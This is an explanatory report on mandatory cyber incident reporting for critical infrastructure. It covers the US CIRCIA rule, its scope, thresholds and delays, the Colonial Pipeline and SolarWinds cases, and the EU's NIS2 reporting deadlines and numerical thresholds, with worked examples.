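# Mandatory cyber incident reporting to governments for critical infrastructure

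## What is mandatory cyber incident reporting, and why do governments require it?

Mandatory cyber incident reporting legally requires operators of essential services, such as power grids, pipelines, banks and hospitals, to tell a government authority when something serious goes wrong in their computer systems. These rules normally set out who must report, which incidents count, how soon the report is due and which office receives it. In the United States, such rules have accumulated sector by sector. *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace* (P’ng, 2025) puts the federal total at 45 requirements under 22 agencies as of September 2023.

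### The basic terms

P’ng follows a 2016 US presidential directive in defining a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or the data on them. Confidentiality is lost when an outsider reads the data, integrity when someone alters it, and availability when the system stops working. The definition does not require an attacker, and it can cover a single infected laptop. Each regime therefore adds a reporting threshold, a test of whether the incident is serious enough to report.

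Critical infrastructure means systems and services whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy, public health or safety. US policy divides it into 16 sectors, including communications, financial services and healthcare. Each reporting rule applies only to its "covered entities", a group that lawmakers or regulators define more narrowly than the sector, so an organisation can work in one of these sectors without having to report.

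Two kinds of office receive reports. A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) gives victims technical help and warns others. A competent authority regulates a sector and can penalise the companies in it. Operators in the European Union notify one or both, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does much of the work of a national CSIRT, while bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulate their own industries.

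### The life of a report

In the detection stage, an engineer at a water utility might find that files on a control-room server will not open. During triage, staff then work out whether the cause is a fault or an attack, which systems it has reached, and whether it passes the reporting threshold.

Under the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which is not yet in operation, the utility would have 72 hours to report an incident once it reasonably believed that a reportable one had occurred. In its proposed rule for carrying out the law, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), CISA accepts that a company may need a limited time for analysis before it can form that belief. The EU's NIS2 directive requires an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72.

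The form covers what kind of attack occurred and what the attacker did. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes CISA's current version, introduced in November 2026, which lists malware, social engineering (tricking staff), hacking techniques and insider threat as categories. Victims are also asked to describe the activity they observed using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard framework for describing attackers' behaviour, so that analysts can match one victim's account with another's.

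CISA acknowledges in its proposed rule that some of the information in initial reports will be wrong, and it would have companies correct and add to it in supplemental reports. CISA's online portal already lets users save a report, update it and share it with colleagues or clients. NIS2 requires the CSIRT or competent authority to respond to the reporter with initial feedback, within 24 hours where possible.

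Analysts then compare the report with others. If three utilities describe the same malicious file, the attacks may be part of one campaign. CIRCIA requires CISA to pass reports to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. If the threat is ongoing, CISA must also immediately search the report for indicators, such as an internet address the attacker used, that it can share without identifying the victim. Other utilities can then check their own systems for the same indicators. The report may also contribute to published statistics, since CISA must publish aggregate findings every quarter and ENISA publishes pooled EU figures.

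### Three other duties that look similar

Data breach notification is the most familiar type of reporting rule. All 50 US states have laws that require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. These laws are meant to protect privacy and consumers, and CISA notes that such rules tend to allow more time for reporting than rules about national or economic security. They also may not require any notice when an attacker stops a utility's pumps without touching customer records.

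Disclosure to investors is public. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives listed companies four business days to disclose a material incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably think important. CSIS's *Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?*, a study from about 2024 based on interviews with more than a dozen security officers, lawyers and officials, found that companies were overreporting because nobody was comfortable defining "material". Shareholders want to know what an attack will cost, but a neighbouring utility wants to know how the attacker got in, and the victim has good reason not to publish that while the vulnerability is still open.

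Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw in a product, whether or not the person reporting it has been attacked. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and vendors and researchers can now use a form to nominate additions. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s new KEV nomination form opens reporting to vendors and researchers*, a flaw must have an identification number, confirmed exploitation and guidance on a remedy to be added. An incident report can lead to a new entry if it identifies the flaw the attacker used.

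### Why victims keep quiet

The economic argument for mandatory reporting is that the victim bears the burden of reporting while others get most of the benefit. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official whom Mascellino quotes, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection." Economists call this kind of benefit a positive externality.

Without a requirement, a company reports an incident only when the benefit to itself exceeds the burden of reporting, which includes staff time, legal fees and embarrassment. Society is better off with the report whenever the combined benefit to the company and everyone else exceeds that burden. Some reports that would benefit society therefore never get filed. In a hypothetical case, a report might cost a utility $50,000 and bring it help worth $10,000, while sparing each of 30 other utilities an expected loss of $5,000. The utility would not file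 the report, even though it would produce a net gain of $110,000.

P'ng, drawing on a review by the US Government Accountability Office, lists reasons victims don't report incidents: fear of publicity, the burden of working with investigators, confusion about which agency to call, and doubt that anything useful will come back. The best evidence of the resulting underreporting comes from Hive, a ransomware group that locked victims' systems and demanded payment. Hive had targeted more than 1,500 organisations in over 80 countries. The FBI obtained the group's victim list and found that only about 20 per cent had reported to law enforcement. This figure covers one gang, and not all its victims were critical infrastructure, but it is based on an actual list of victims. Other figures, such as a CISA official's belief that about a quarter of ransomware intrusions get reported, are estimates.

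A government could try to lower *c* or raise *b* instead of compelling companies to report. P’ng doubts that this would be enough. The most attractive inducement would be immunity from lawsuits and penalties over the incident itself, and a government that offered it would give up holding negligent companies to account. P’ng prefers the model of infectious disease law, which requires health practitioners to report certain diagnoses because one patient's illness threatens others. The comparison is useful, but a doctor who reports a case of measles is reporting on somebody else, whereas a hacked company has to report on itself, with its reputation and legal position at stake. Governments should therefore expect more reluctance from companies than from doctors.

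The argument also depends on *B* being large, which a legal duty to report cannot guarantee. If an agency never reads the reports, *B* is zero and the mandate creates work without any benefit. One security officer told CSIS that many larger companies know about the vulnerabilities in CISA's alerts before the agency posts them. Smaller operators have fewer specialists, so they presumably have more to gain.

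### Four uses, and the different rules they need

Governments say the reports have four main uses: warning other potential victims, helping the victim that reported, compiling statistics, and supervising companies' security. All four appear in official justifications, often together, but a legislature pursuing only one would write quite a different law depending on which it chose.

| Use | What the report needs to contain | When it is needed | Who should receive it |
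|---|---|---|---|
| Warning others | Technical traces of the attack, even uncertain ones | Within hours | A CSIRT that can pass them on without the victim's name |
| Helping the victim | What has failed, and whom to call | While the attack is under way | A CSIRT with staff to spare |
| Statistics | Comparable answers from many organisations | Once the facts have settled | A body that can pool reports across sectors |
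| Supervision | Causes, and the defences that were in place | After the investigation | The competent authority |

The first conflict is between speed and accuracy. A warning that arrives after a month of forensic work is too late for the next victim, while a statistician can wait a month for better data. Staged reporting, with an early notice and later corrections, serves both needs, but it means more paperwork for a company in the middle of an emergency.

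The volume of reports is also disputed. Many companies that commented before CISA drafted its rule asked for a high reporting threshold, partly to avoid overwhelming the agency. CISA replied that it worried more about receiving too few reports, since it needs enough cases to compare to tell a campaign from an isolated incident. One commenter, G. Rattray, said CISA would have to decide whether it wanted to characterise threats or understand weaknesses, because the two require different reports.

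Supervision conflicts most with the other purposes of reporting. If a company expects its regulator to use a report against it, it will have lawyers write the report, and they have good reason to leave out the frank account of what failed, which would help others most. Some regimes respond with a use restriction, a legal limit on what the government may do with the information. But if a regulator can never act on what it learns from reports, it loses one of its better sources of information for supervision.

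Helping the victim is the weakest reason to make reporting mandatory, since a company that wants help can ask for it. Governments also cannot promise help, and P’ng points out that the FBI cannot guarantee its involvement in every reported case. Reports can also be used for criminal investigation, which overlaps with the other four purposes. P’ng would send every report to both the FBI and CISA, and the US Justice Department objected in 2022 that CIRCIA sidelined the FBI.

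### From voluntary sharing to legal duty

For years the US government relied mainly on voluntary information sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set up a framework for this that industry still values. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reported that three dozen business groups were pressing Congress to renew the law before it expired in December 2026.

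Meanwhile, governments introduced compulsory rules piecemeal. From 2013, US defence contractors had to report certain incidents within 72 hours of discovery. The EU's first NIS directive brought in notification rules for energy, transport, finance, health and other sectors in 2018. But no single US agency could see all the attacks on the country's critical infrastructure, as the congressional sponsors of CIRCIA complained. In March 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which reviewed US cyber policy, had pointed to the lack of any mandate to collect incident data systematically.

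Two attacks led to legislation addressing that complaint. In the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, attackers used Orion, a software product sold by the company SolarWinds, to reach its customers, including nine federal agencies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators in February 2021 that threat intelligence is a matter of connecting dots, and that the dots were scattered inside and outside the public sector. The government had no way to see the evidence from all the victims together.

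The SolarWinds breach also showed that a duty to report may produce little information. Federal agencies already had to report incidents to CISA within an hour of discovering them, and major ones to Congress. CyberScoop's *Colonial Pipeline didn’t tell CISA about ransomware incident* describes a May 2021 hearing at which Senator Gary Peters complained that two departments had told Congress little more than that "something happened". The health department's security chief replied that her staff had quickly decided the breach was not a major incident.

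By the time of that hearing, a second attack had become the main concern. On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, discovered ransomware in its office systems and shut the pipeline down. Service stations ran out of fuel. The company told the FBI, which told CISA. Breaking Defense's *CISA lacks key data on Colonial hack* (2021) reported that four days later CISA still lacked the information it needed to explain to other companies how to detect and contain the same ransomware. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, testified that he did not think Colonial would have contacted the agency on its own.

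Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, disputed this a month later. In the hearing transcript, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), he says that the company contacted CISA together with the FBI on the first day and spoke to every organization that might help. He also says that he kept the ransom payment, about $4.4 million, as confidential as possible. The disagreement is over what Colonial would have done unprompted, since nobody disputes that the law left the choice to Colonial or that CISA had too little technical detail.

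A reporting deadline would have solved only part of this problem. If a 72-hour clock had started on 7 May, Colonial's report would have been due on 10 May, the day before Wales testified. CISA would have had the company's own account without depending on the FBI. But that account could have included only what investigators had found by then, and Wales called the lack of detail unsurprising so early on.

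The Senate Republican Policy Committee (2021) noted in June that the Colonial Pipeline attack had revived debate over compulsory notification in both chambers of Congress. The Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to report incidents to CISA. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) recounts that fear of Russian cyberattacks after the invasion of Ukraine made the legislation more urgent. President Biden signed CIRCIA in March 2022. Its final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November.

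## What would the US cross-sector law, CIRCIA, require, and why is it still unfinished?

CIRCIA does not yet require any company to report anything. Congress wrote the deadlines into the 2022 law but left CISA to decide, by regulation, which organisations must meet them and for which incidents. CISA published its proposed rule on 4 April 2024 but had not issued a final one by 10 November 2026.

### What Congress fixed and what it left open

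Congress required organizations to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA cannot lengthen these deadlines because they are in the statute. On most other points, Congress set limits and let CISA choose within them.

| Question | What the 2022 law says | What CISA's rule has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Organisations in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, chosen in light of the harm an attack could do, the likelihood of one, and how far it could disrupt critical infrastructure | The tests that make an organisation a covered entity |
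| Which incidents? | "Substantial" ones, with a minimum level of harm | The exact definition |
| How soon? | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments | How to calculate the deadlines |
| What about updates? | Victims must report substantial new or different information | What counts as new, and when to send it |
| What about duplicates? | No second report if another federal agency gets a substantially similar one | What counts as similar |

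The minimum level of harm set by Congress matters to the debate over scope because CISA may raise the threshold for reporting, and so receive fewer reports, but may not lower it. CISA's proposal stays close to the minimum, which the agency considers high enough to exclude routine incidents.

Congress also barred CISA from enforcing the duty against state, local and tribal governments, and CISA accepts that the requirement is "unenforceable" against them. Its definition of a local government includes special districts and local public authorities, so a city-owned water utility could have an unenforceable legal duty to report.

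### Who would have to report

To be covered, an organisation must first belong to one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. CISA says the overwhelming majority of organisations do, and its examples include grocery stores, car manufacturers, nursing homes and cemeteries. Law firms, advertising agencies, think tanks and political parties generally fall outside the sectors.

An organisation in a critical infrastructure sector would have to report if it met either a size test or an activity test. CISA's size test uses the employee or annual revenue limits that the US Small Business Administration sets for each industry, and any company above its industry's limit would be a covered entity.

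The activity test applies whatever the organisation's size. CISA proposes 16 criteria, which include:

- water systems and public sewage works serving more than 3,300 people
- hospitals with at least 100 beds, and the small rural hospitals that federal law designates "critical access"
- local governments and emergency services for populations of at least 50,000
- school districts with at least 1,000 students
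- telephone, internet and broadcasting companies
- banks and federally insured credit unions
- power companies that already have to report incidents under grid reliability standards or to the Department of Energy
- companies that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government.

These criteria do not match the sectors one for one. Schools and election technology have their own, while food and agriculture, dams and commercial facilities have none. In those three sectors, whether an organization must report would depend mostly on the size test, so a large supermarket chain would have to report and a small one would not.

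CISA defends the size test with figures on victims. Verizon's 2022 report on data breaches covered 2,701 incidents in which the victim's size was known, and 636 of them (24 per cent) hit organisations with more than 1,000 employees. In the 2023 edition, the figure was 489 out of 1,183 (41 per cent). Only about 0.1 per cent of US companies are that large. The comparison probably overstates how much more at risk large companies are, since they are better at detecting attacks and each has far more computers and staff to attack. Even after a large correction for this, they would still be over-represented among victims.

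Together the two tests would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations. CISA's analysis of the effect on small organisations counts 310,855 of that size, which would be about 98 per cent of the total. Small companies can be covered only through the activity test, so by this count most covered entities would qualify through that test rather than the size limit.

### Which incidents would count

Under the proposal, an incident is substantial if it leads to at least one of four kinds of impact.

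| Impact | How bad it must be | An example that would probably count |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | "Substantial", judged by factors such as the type, volume and duration of the loss | Attackers flood a service with traffic and keep customers out for an extended period |
| Harm to the safety and resiliency of operations | "Serious", judged by the hazard, scale and duration | An attack makes the release of a dangerous water-treatment chemical significantly more likely |
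| Disruption of business, or of the supply of goods and services | No stated level, but CISA reads in some significance | A hospital cannot operate because ransomware has hit its medical records supplier |
| Unauthorised access through a supplier | Any such access | A tampered software update lets an intruder into business systems, even if no data is known to have left |

CIRCIA would require organisations to report an incident only if it has actually caused harm. The 2016 presidential directive's definition of a cyber incident also included events that were about to cause damage. Under CIRCIA, organisations would not have to report blocked phishing emails, failed login attempts or attacks that a firewall stops. The law also excludes authorised security tests that go wrong.

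Congress had told CISA to consider how sophisticated or novel an attack was, but CISA decided that this should not affect the threshold for the first three impacts. An old, simple technique that still works is worth warning people about, and the victim may not know in the first few days how sophisticated the attack was. Many companies wanted to report only attacks on critical systems. CISA refused, partly because each company would then have to decide in advance which of its systems were critical.

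The supplier category is the broadest because it requires no damage beyond the access itself. CISA traces it to the SolarWinds attack and the attack on Kaseya, whose software and services other firms used to run their computers. Such attacks may do little harm to each customer but great harm overall, so CISA wants reports even from customers with minor damage to see how far an attack has spread.

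The definition covers the Colonial Pipeline attack. The proposed criteria include pipeline operators under Transportation Security Administration rules, so Colonial would almost certainly be a covered entity. The company shut the pipeline down itself, but disruption still counts when a victim switches something off to contain an attack, because it would not have happened without the attack. Colonial's 72 hours to report could have begun before it knew how the attackers got in.

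Colonial would also have had to tell CISA about the ransom it paid. If it paid within 72 hours of recognising the incident, it could have reported the attack and the payment together by the end of that period. A later payment would have needed its own report within 24 hours. The payment duty would also apply when there is no incident to report, such as when a victim pays criminals who threaten an attack that never comes.

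Whether a break-in meets the definition can depend heavily on the route the attacker takes. Suppose a water utility serving 20,000 people knows of a flaw in its web server but cannot yet repair it, so it steps up its monitoring instead. An intruder gets in through the flaw, and staff remove the intruder before anything else happens. The utility is a covered entity, but it has lost no service, nobody's safety is at risk, and the loss of confidentiality is too slight to be substantial. CISA gives almost the same example of an incident that would probably not qualify.

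If the intruder had instead used a password stolen from the utility's IT contractor, the utility would have to report the attack, even if the damage were the same. That requirement makes sense because the contractor's other customers may be exposed. But other utilities may be running the same unrepaired web server, and CISA would hear about the web server attack only if the utility volunteered the information.

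### What a victim would have to send and keep

A covered entity would report through a web form, either directly or through a third party such as a law firm. CISA proposes to ask for:

- the affected systems, with their functions, technical details and locations
- when the incident began, when staff detected it, and how long any intruder had access
- the effect on operations, and the kinds of information taken
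- the flaws the attacker exploited, down to the product and version
- the defences that were in place
- the attacker's methods, indicators such as suspicious network traffic, and a sample of any malicious software
- anything known about who was responsible
- what the victim has done in response, and who is helping.

The victim must supply each item only "to the extent such information is available and applicable", so a report with few details can still meet the deadline. A ransom report would add the demand, the amount paid, whether the criminals' decryption tool worked, and the payment instructions, which would give investigators a virtual currency address to trace.

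Of the items in a report, a victim's lawyers will probably be most reluctant to put the description of its defences in writing, even though CIRCIA restricts how regulators may use it.

After its first report, a victim would have to send a supplemental report "promptly" whenever it learned something substantially new or different, including any required detail it lacked at first. This duty would continue until the victim notified CISA that the incident was over and fully resolved, though sending that notice would be optional.

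Victims would also have to preserve evidence: messages exchanged with the attackers, system logs, copies of affected machines, payment records and any forensic reports. They would not have to create records they did not already have. They would have to keep the evidence for at least two years after the most recent required report, so each required supplemental report would restart the period. The preservation requirement would apply even to a company that did not have to report to CISA because it had reported to another agency.

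The exemption for substantially similar reports would apply only if the other agency collects functionally equivalent information, sets a deadline that leaves time to pass the report to CISA within CIRCIA's limits, and has an agreement with CISA to share reports. CISA did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. CIRCIA leaves all other federal reporting duties in place, so without such agreements it would add another report to those a company already files.

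### Is the scope too wide?

CISA expected to receive 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, or about two for every three covered entities. It put the total cost at $2.6 billion, or roughly $12,000 per report, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. Industry's largest cost would be reading and interpreting the rule, followed by preserving records and then writing reports. A covered entity with one incident would spend about $4,140 on average.

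These figures now need updating because they assumed an earlier start. The benefits are also hard to judge because CISA's summary describes them only in words, as earlier warnings, safer products and more criminals caught. Spread over the period, the cost comes to $244.6 million a year. To cover that, the system would need to prevent about 245 incidents a year costing $1 million each. That seems possible for a warning system covering 16 sectors, but the proposal can't show that reports would lead to warnings in time.

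*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, summarises companies' main complaints about the rule. Companies said that it would cover too many organisations, flood CISA with reports of minor incidents and require too much sensitive information from victims, and that CISA had done too little to fit it to existing requirements. Some of the law's congressional sponsors have also objected that the rule's scope is too wide.

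CISA's first argument for broad coverage is based on the wording of the law. Congress listed three factors for choosing covered entities: the consequences of an attack, the likelihood of one, and the potential to disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA treats these as aspects of risk to weigh together, rather than covering only organisations that score highly on all three. Its example is a company with sensitive intellectual property, the theft of which could harm national security without disrupting any infrastructure. CISA adds that the narrower reading would produce too few reports from each sector for useful analysis.

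CIRCIA's text partly supports CISA. Congress told the agency to base its description of covered entities on the three factors and set no minimum score for any of them. But those factors don't require CISA to cover every large company in 16 sectors. CISA says it did not try to capture as many reports as the law allows, which suggests that it chose this breadth and could revise it.

If all the reports expected from 2026 to 2033 arrived evenly, CISA would receive about 72 a day. That does not sound unmanageable, despite fears of a flood of reports, and CISA believes that modern tools for handling large data sets can cope with high volumes. But people still have to follow up the important reports. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency was preparing to hire while it finalised the rule.

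The estimate also assumes that companies will apply the threshold as CISA intends, but they may overreport, which could push the real number well above 72 a day. "Substantial" and "serious" leave about as much room for doubt as "material", the word that already leads companies to overreport to the SEC, and CISA tells companies that are unsure to report or to call and ask.

*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes CISA's response when companies repeated these complaints at public meetings in June 2026. Many speakers wanted to abolish the size test. On CISA's figures, this would exempt relatively few organisations, but they would be the largest ones, and almost nobody in food, dams and commercial facilities would still have to report. CISA made no commitment, but officials kept asking critics for specific wording and objective criteria,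 which suggests that they were considering adjusting individual tests.

Speakers also objected to the 72-hour deadline and to the amount of information due within it. CISA had little room to extend the deadline, and responded that companies could add information later in supplemental reports. It was more open to changing what the reports must contain. Some speakers warned that a government database of companies' system designs and unrepaired weaknesses would itself be a target, and CISA invited suggestions for requiring less information. Fein and colleagues, lawyers at a firm with a cybersecurity practice, still expect the requirements to change little overall. They also note that CISA has not decided whether the rule would apply to companies or infrastructure outside the United States.

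### Why the rule is late

The law required CISA to propose a rule by 15 March 2024 and issue the final rule within 18 months of the proposal. The proposal appeared 20 days late, which put the final deadline in early October 2025. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported that the government's regulatory agenda now listed the final rule for May 2026.

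On 13 February 2026, CISA announced seven online town halls for March and April to hear more about the rule's scope and burden. The next day, funding lapsed for its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, and did not resume until the end of April. CISA held none of the meetings and rescheduled them as four sessions from 15 to 18 June.

The shutdown therefore delayed the rule by about three months. It does not explain the rest of the delay, since CISA had given up on the October 2025 deadline six months before funding lapsed. Wiley attributes the extra time to strong opposition. The agenda for the June meetings supports this explanation, because more than two years after publishing its proposal, CISA was still asking which organizations and incidents the rule should cover.

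In July the government set a new target of September 2026 for the final rule. Late that month, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, almost exactly a year after the statutory deadline. The review can take up to 90 days, until 30 December. Companies can use that time to press for further changes, as Wiley pointed out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

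Meanwhile, CISA has improved the voluntary system. Its November 2026 reporting form already collects some of the information the proposal would require. Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies must currently report to CISA, but pipeline operators must also do so under Transportation Security Administration orders. Other organisations can use the form voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what they submit from public disclosure. CISA did not say whether companies will use the same form once CIRCIA takes effect.

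## What must operators in the European Union report?

Operators of essential services in most EU countries must already report serious cyber incidents. The duty comes from NIS2, a directive that the EU adopted in December 2022. A directive binds governments rather than companies, so each of the 27 member states must write it into national law, a step called transposition. States may also set stricter rules. What a hospital must report can therefore depend on its country, a problem that was worse under the directive that NIS2 replaced.

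### What the 2016 directive left open

The first Network and Information Security Directive (NIS1), adopted in 2016, applied to operators of essential services in seven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. These operators had to report incidents with a "significant" impact on the continuity of their services without undue delay.

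National thresholds diverged because NIS1 listed the factors that made an incident significant but gave no numbers. Governments were to consider how many users an incident affected, how long it lasted and how large an area it covered. Each government could decide whether a day without water for 1,000 households was significant. Each also chose which companies counted as operators of essential services, so similar utilities on either side of a border could face different thresholds, or only one might have to report.

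NIS1 also covered online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers, and the Commission did set common reporting thresholds for these in a 2018 regulation. Among other incidents, they had to report outages of more than 5 million user-hours (one user-hour is one user cut off for one hour) and breaches affecting more than 100,000 users.

In *Getting Critical*, the lawyers Walden and Michels (2022) called the case for a law that treats every cloud service as critical infrastructure under-developed at best. A company may be unable to operate without one cloud service but use another only to back up files. Microsoft, a large cloud provider, funded their work, but the objection is fair and applies equally to the thresholds that now govern the industry.

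### Who has to report under NIS2

NIS2 covers 18 sectors, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. The sectors it added include waste water, public administration, space, postal services, food, chemicals and some manufacturing.

Governments no longer select most of the operators. A company in one of the 18 sectors is generally covered if it is at least medium-sized, which the EU defines as having 50 or more staff, or a turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. The directive also covers some organisations whatever their size. Its text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), lists telecom providers, central government bodies and any company that is a country's only supplier of an essential service.

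The size rule greatly increases the number of covered entities. In France, the total would rise from about 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000, according to LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026).

NIS2 divides covered entities into "essential" and "important" ones, which have the same reporting duties. Large companies in the most critical sectors, such as energy and health, are essential, while most medium-sized companies and companies in other covered sectors, such as food, are important. Authorities can inspect essential entities at any time but generally supervise important ones only after seeing evidence of a problem.

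The two classes also face different fines. NIS1 required states to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties but let them choose the amounts. Under NIS2, the maximum fine in national law must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and at least €7 million or 1.4 per cent for important entities, whichever is higher in each case. These fines apply to failures to report as well as to poor security.

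### What Article 23 requires

Article 23 of NIS2 contains the reporting rules. An incident is significant, and therefore reportable, if it meets either of these tests:

- It has caused, or is capable of causing, severe operational disruption of the entity's services or financial loss for the entity.
- It has affected, or is capable of affecting, other people or organisations by causing considerable damage, whether material or not.

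The words "capable of" make NIS2's reporting threshold lower than CIRCIA's, which would require actual harm. If staff removed an intruder from a water utility's control system before any harm occurred, the utility would probably still have to report under NIS2, because the intruder could have stopped the pumps.

The threshold still requires an incident, which NIS2 defines as an event that compromises data or services. If the utility's defences had kept the intruder out, the event would have been a near miss, which operators may report voluntarily.

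In countries where reports go to the competent authority, it must forward them to the CSIRT. The reports follow a fixed sequence:

| Report | Deadline | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Whether the entity suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries could be affected |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces of the attack |
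| Intermediate report | When the CSIRT or authority asks | The current status |
| Final report | One month after the notification | A full description, the likely cause, the remedies and any effects in other countries |

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the entity sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month after it finishes handling the incident. Trust service providers, which issue electronic signatures and certificates, must send the full notification within 24 hours if the incident affects those services.

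Sending the early warning quickly does not shorten the time an operator has for the notification, because the 24-hour deadline for the warning and the 72-hour deadline for the notification run from the same moment. The early warning requires very little information, so an operator can send one before knowing how an attacker got in.

Operators must also, "where appropriate", tell the users of a service about a significant incident that is likely to disrupt it. If a serious threat could affect users, the operator must tell them what they can do to protect themselves. For example, an electricity company might have to warn customers that criminals are using stolen account details to send false bills.

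The directive leaves the operator to judge when a warning is appropriate. But if disclosure is in the public interest, the authorities may, after consulting the operator, inform the public themselves or order the operator to do so. France plans to give this power to its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. *Projet de loi NIS 2* (Loupia, 2026) explains that ANSSI could make a hospital or telecom company warn its users, or could announce the attack itself.

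### The numbers for digital providers

Article 23 contains no figures, but it required the Commission to supply them for digital providers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) does so for cloud services, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several other types of company. An incident is significant if it meets any one of the regulation's criteria. Those that apply to every type of provider are:

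- direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower
- theft of the provider's trade secrets
- a person's death, or considerable damage to a person's health
- a break-in that appears malicious and could cause severe disruption.

For the first three, an incident counts if it is capable of causing the harm, even if it has not done so. The fourth covers an intruder who has hidden in a network to disrupt it later.

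The financial test is strict for large companies. The 5 per cent figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €10 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion has the same €500,000 threshold as one with €10 million. When calculating their losses, providers must include lost revenue, overtime, legal fees and compensation to customers, but not fines, insurance premiums or the cost of later improvements.

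Each type of provider also has its own limits for outages:

| Service | Completely unavailable | Slow or partly working |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, managed IT services and content delivery networks | More than 30 minutes | More than 5 per cent of EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller, for over an hour |
| Domain name services, which translate web addresses into network addresses | More than 30 minutes | Average response time above 10 seconds for over an hour |
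| Data centres | Any length of time | More than an hour, however few users |
| Online marketplaces | Any length of time, for more than 5 per cent of EU users or 1 million | The same numbers of users, for any length of time |

Planned maintenance does not count as a reportable incident. Smaller incidents can count together if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly exceed the financial limit. Only financial losses are added together, so three 20-minute outages at a cloud provider would not count as a one-hour outage.

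### A cloud outage, step by step

Suppose a cloud storage company has 8 million users in the EU and an annual turnover of €60 million. At 09:00 on Tuesday 1 December, a faulty software update slows the service for 600,000 users. At 09:20 the service fails for everyone. It comes back at 09:40 but remains slow for some users until 09:55.

A slow service meets this criterion if it affects more than 5 per cent of users or 1 million users, whichever is smaller, for more than an hour. The lower figure here is 5 per cent, or 400,000 users. The incident affected more people than that but lasted only 55 minutes, so it does not meet the criterion.

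The service was down for everyone for only 20 minutes, but under the regulation's preamble, providers should measure a complete outage until service returns to its previous level. The outage therefore lasted from 09:20 to 09:55, or 35 minutes. This exceeds the 30-minute limit, so the company has to report it.

The deadlines start when the company becomes "aware" of a significant incident. According to the same preamble, this happens once an initial assessment makes the company reasonably certain that the incident has occurred. If engineers reach that point at 10:30 on Tuesday, the early warning is due by 10:30 on Wednesday and the notification by 10:30 on Friday. If the company sends the notification that Friday, 4 December, the final report is due by 4 January.

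If full service had returned at 09:45, the complete outage would have lasted 25 minutes, and whether the company had to report it would depend on its losses. Losses of €120,000 would be well below the €500,000 limit. But if the same fault had already cost it €400,000 in September, the two incidents together would exceed the limit, and the company would have to report them as one.

If a suspected attacker had altered even one customer's files, the company would have to report the incident, however brief, because the user thresholds for compromised data apply only when there is no sign of malice.

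The old rules would not have required a report of the original outage. Eight million users without service for 20 minutes is about 2.7 million user-hours, roughly half the 2018 limit. The new limits will therefore bring in many more reports of ordinary technical failures. Some will concern services that nobody urgently needed, because a 35-minute failure counts the same whether customers use the service to run a hospital or to store holiday photographs.

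### What the other sectors have instead

NIS2 allows but does not require the Commission to set numerical thresholds for other sectors. Without them, a hospital, railway or food producer has to start from the general wording of Article 23. If ransomware locked a hospital's appointment system for three hours while staff worked on paper, managers could reasonably disagree about whether this was "severe operational disruption".

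The wording is also unclear. "Severe" describes operational disruption, but it may not apply to "financial loss". If it doesn't, any loss could make an incident reportable, which is unlikely to be the intention. Article 23 also refers to incidents that have a significant impact, but then includes those that are only capable of causing harm. The Commission has resolved this for digital providers by including hidden intrusions, but there is no equivalent text for electricity companies.

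Companies find the directive's general language hard to apply. Galvão, Coelho and Campos (2026), in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation*, worked with a large European manufacturer to turn NIS2 into practical measures. They found that its legal terms are hard for technical staff and managers to interpret and do not correspond directly to security controls. The study covers one company and mostly concerns security measures, but security teams face the same difficulty, with less time, when they decide whether an incident is "severe".

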